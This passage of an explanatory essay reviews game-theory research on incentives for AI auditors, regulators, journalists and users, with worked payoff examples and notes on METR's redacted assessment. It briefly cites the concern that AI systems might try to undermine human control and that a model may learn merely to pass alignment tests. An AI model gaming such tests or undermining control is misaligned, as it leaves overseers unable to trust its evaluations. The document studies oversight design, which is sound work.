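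The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), raises a problem for anyone checking the auditor. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Even people who had seen the removed evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. A government could hardly tell from the published version whether METR had missed something.

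In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, says she wants outside groups to verify companies' safety claims, but points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies rarely make standard claims that an outsider could prove wrong, and a good score on an alignment test may mean only that the model learned in training to pass it. If Cotra is right, the detection rate for this danger isn't yet defined, because auditors haven't agreed on what would count as detecting it. An auditor could more easily establish whether a company had skipped a required test or safeguard, and Bova's payments seem better suited to violations of that kind.

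### What keeps regulators honest

Good tests do little if auditors don't bother to run them. Bova has co-written several papers with larger teams about what might motivate regulators to do their job properly. The regulators in these papers, like his auditors, can either pay for effective oversight or save money by cutting corners.

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2026) models users, developers and regulators. Users decide whether to adopt AI, and regulators receive funding when users adopt it. In the basic version, effective regulation costs a regulator money and brings in nothing extra, so regulators cut corners no matter how severely unsafe developers are punished.

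A government reward for regulators helps only up to a point. Alalawi and colleagues describe it as a reward for doing a good job, but in their model regulators receive it only when they catch an unsafe developer, which makes it a bounty. In one of their examples, effective regulation costs 0.5, each catch brings in a net 1.5, and all users adopt AI. Effective regulation is then worthwhile only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Developers save 0.5 by skipping safety but lose 1.5 if caught, so they prefer safety once more than a third of regulators are effective. Regulators therefore become lax as developers become safer, and unsafe development returns. This cycle supports Bova's case against paying auditors for each violation they catch.

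The cycle can stop if users adopt AI only when they know the regulator is effective. Suppose regulators receive 4 in funding when users adopt AI. If everyone else behaves well, an effective regulator earns 3.5 and one that cuts corners earns nothing, so regulators no longer need violations to earn money. But if effective regulation costs 5, regulators lose money by doing it, and the arrangement fails.

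Alalawi and colleagues' result supports the logic of the vigilant incentive, although they do not test it. Regulators again have a regular income that they lose if they do poor work, but here users take it away, so no government has to reclaim it. The main limit is that the model assumes users know each regulator's reputation accurately and effective regulators catch every unsafe developer. To make reputations more reliable, the team proposes that governments register AI models and ask regulators to publish their planned tests in advance. Outsiders could then see whether a regulator had looked properly, even if it found nothing.

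Journalists might also provide this information. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add media and other commentators to the three existing players. Commentators can pay to investigate, or guess. They gain reputation when their advice to users is right and lose it when it is wrong. If all users follow their advice, investigation pays when

chance that a guess is wrong × (gain from being right + loss from being wrong) > cost of investigating.

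If a guess is wrong half the time and bad advice brings a loss of 1, an investigation that costs 0.5 is worthwhile for any gain from being right. An investigation that costs 5 is worthwhile only if that gain is above 9. The team therefore treats the cost of investigation as the main limit on what media can do, and recommends that developers and regulators be more open.

Who the commentators investigate also matters. When they investigate developers well, developers can become safe without effective regulators, and regulators stop making an effort. When they investigate regulators, everyone can keep doing their job as long as investigating is worth its cost, the regulators' funding exceeds the cost of good regulation, and the punishment for unsafe development exceeds the cost of safety. This result supports vigilant incentives if journalists can help a government find out which auditors have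 been careless. But investigations in the model always uncover the truth, and METR's experience suggests that even confidential access may not be enough to answer the hardest questions.

Balabanova and colleagues also had language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the four roles in a single round. As the theory predicts, commentators investigated when their reputation stood to gain enough. But regulators mostly cut corners even when commentators were investigating them, which contradicts the theory. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, another 2025 paper that Bova co-wrote, puts language models in the roles of users, developers and regulators, and finds them more distrustful than the theory predicts. These results are a mild warning that cooperation may be harder to establish than in theory. They are weak evidence about vigilant incentives, because a language model choosing between two options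 in a prompt has no money or business to lose, and different models play differently.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) returns to users and developers but has them interact repeatedly. Users can check whether a system is safe, at a cost, and trusting a developer means checking less often. The paper finds that AI becomes safe and widely used when the penalty for unsafe development exceeds the extra cost of safety and users can still afford to check at least occasionally. Otherwise, the population may settle into using unsafe AI or not using AI at all.

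Both conditions matter because trust makes users less likely to check. Against users who check every time and leave after one bad experience, an unsafe developer makes only one sale, so safety can be more profitable even with a small penalty. But once all developers are safe, checking uses resources without any benefit, so users who don't check do better. If everyone stops checking, only the penalty keeps developers safe. Users can save resources by checking closely at first and rarely afterwards. Over ten rounds, a user who checks the first three times and then one time in four does a little under half as much checking as one who checks every time.

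The result supports Bova's view that somebody has to keep checking developers even when violations become rare, which is what the vigilant incentive pays auditors to do. But the model leaves out the difficulty of detecting violations. Regulators are not players in it, and every unsafe developer whose product a user adopts incurs the penalty. If auditors caught only 60% of these developers, the penalty would have to be at least 1.67 times the cost of safety to deter developers whose users never check. In an AI race, that cost includes a smaller chance of winning the prize, so the penalty would have to be very large.
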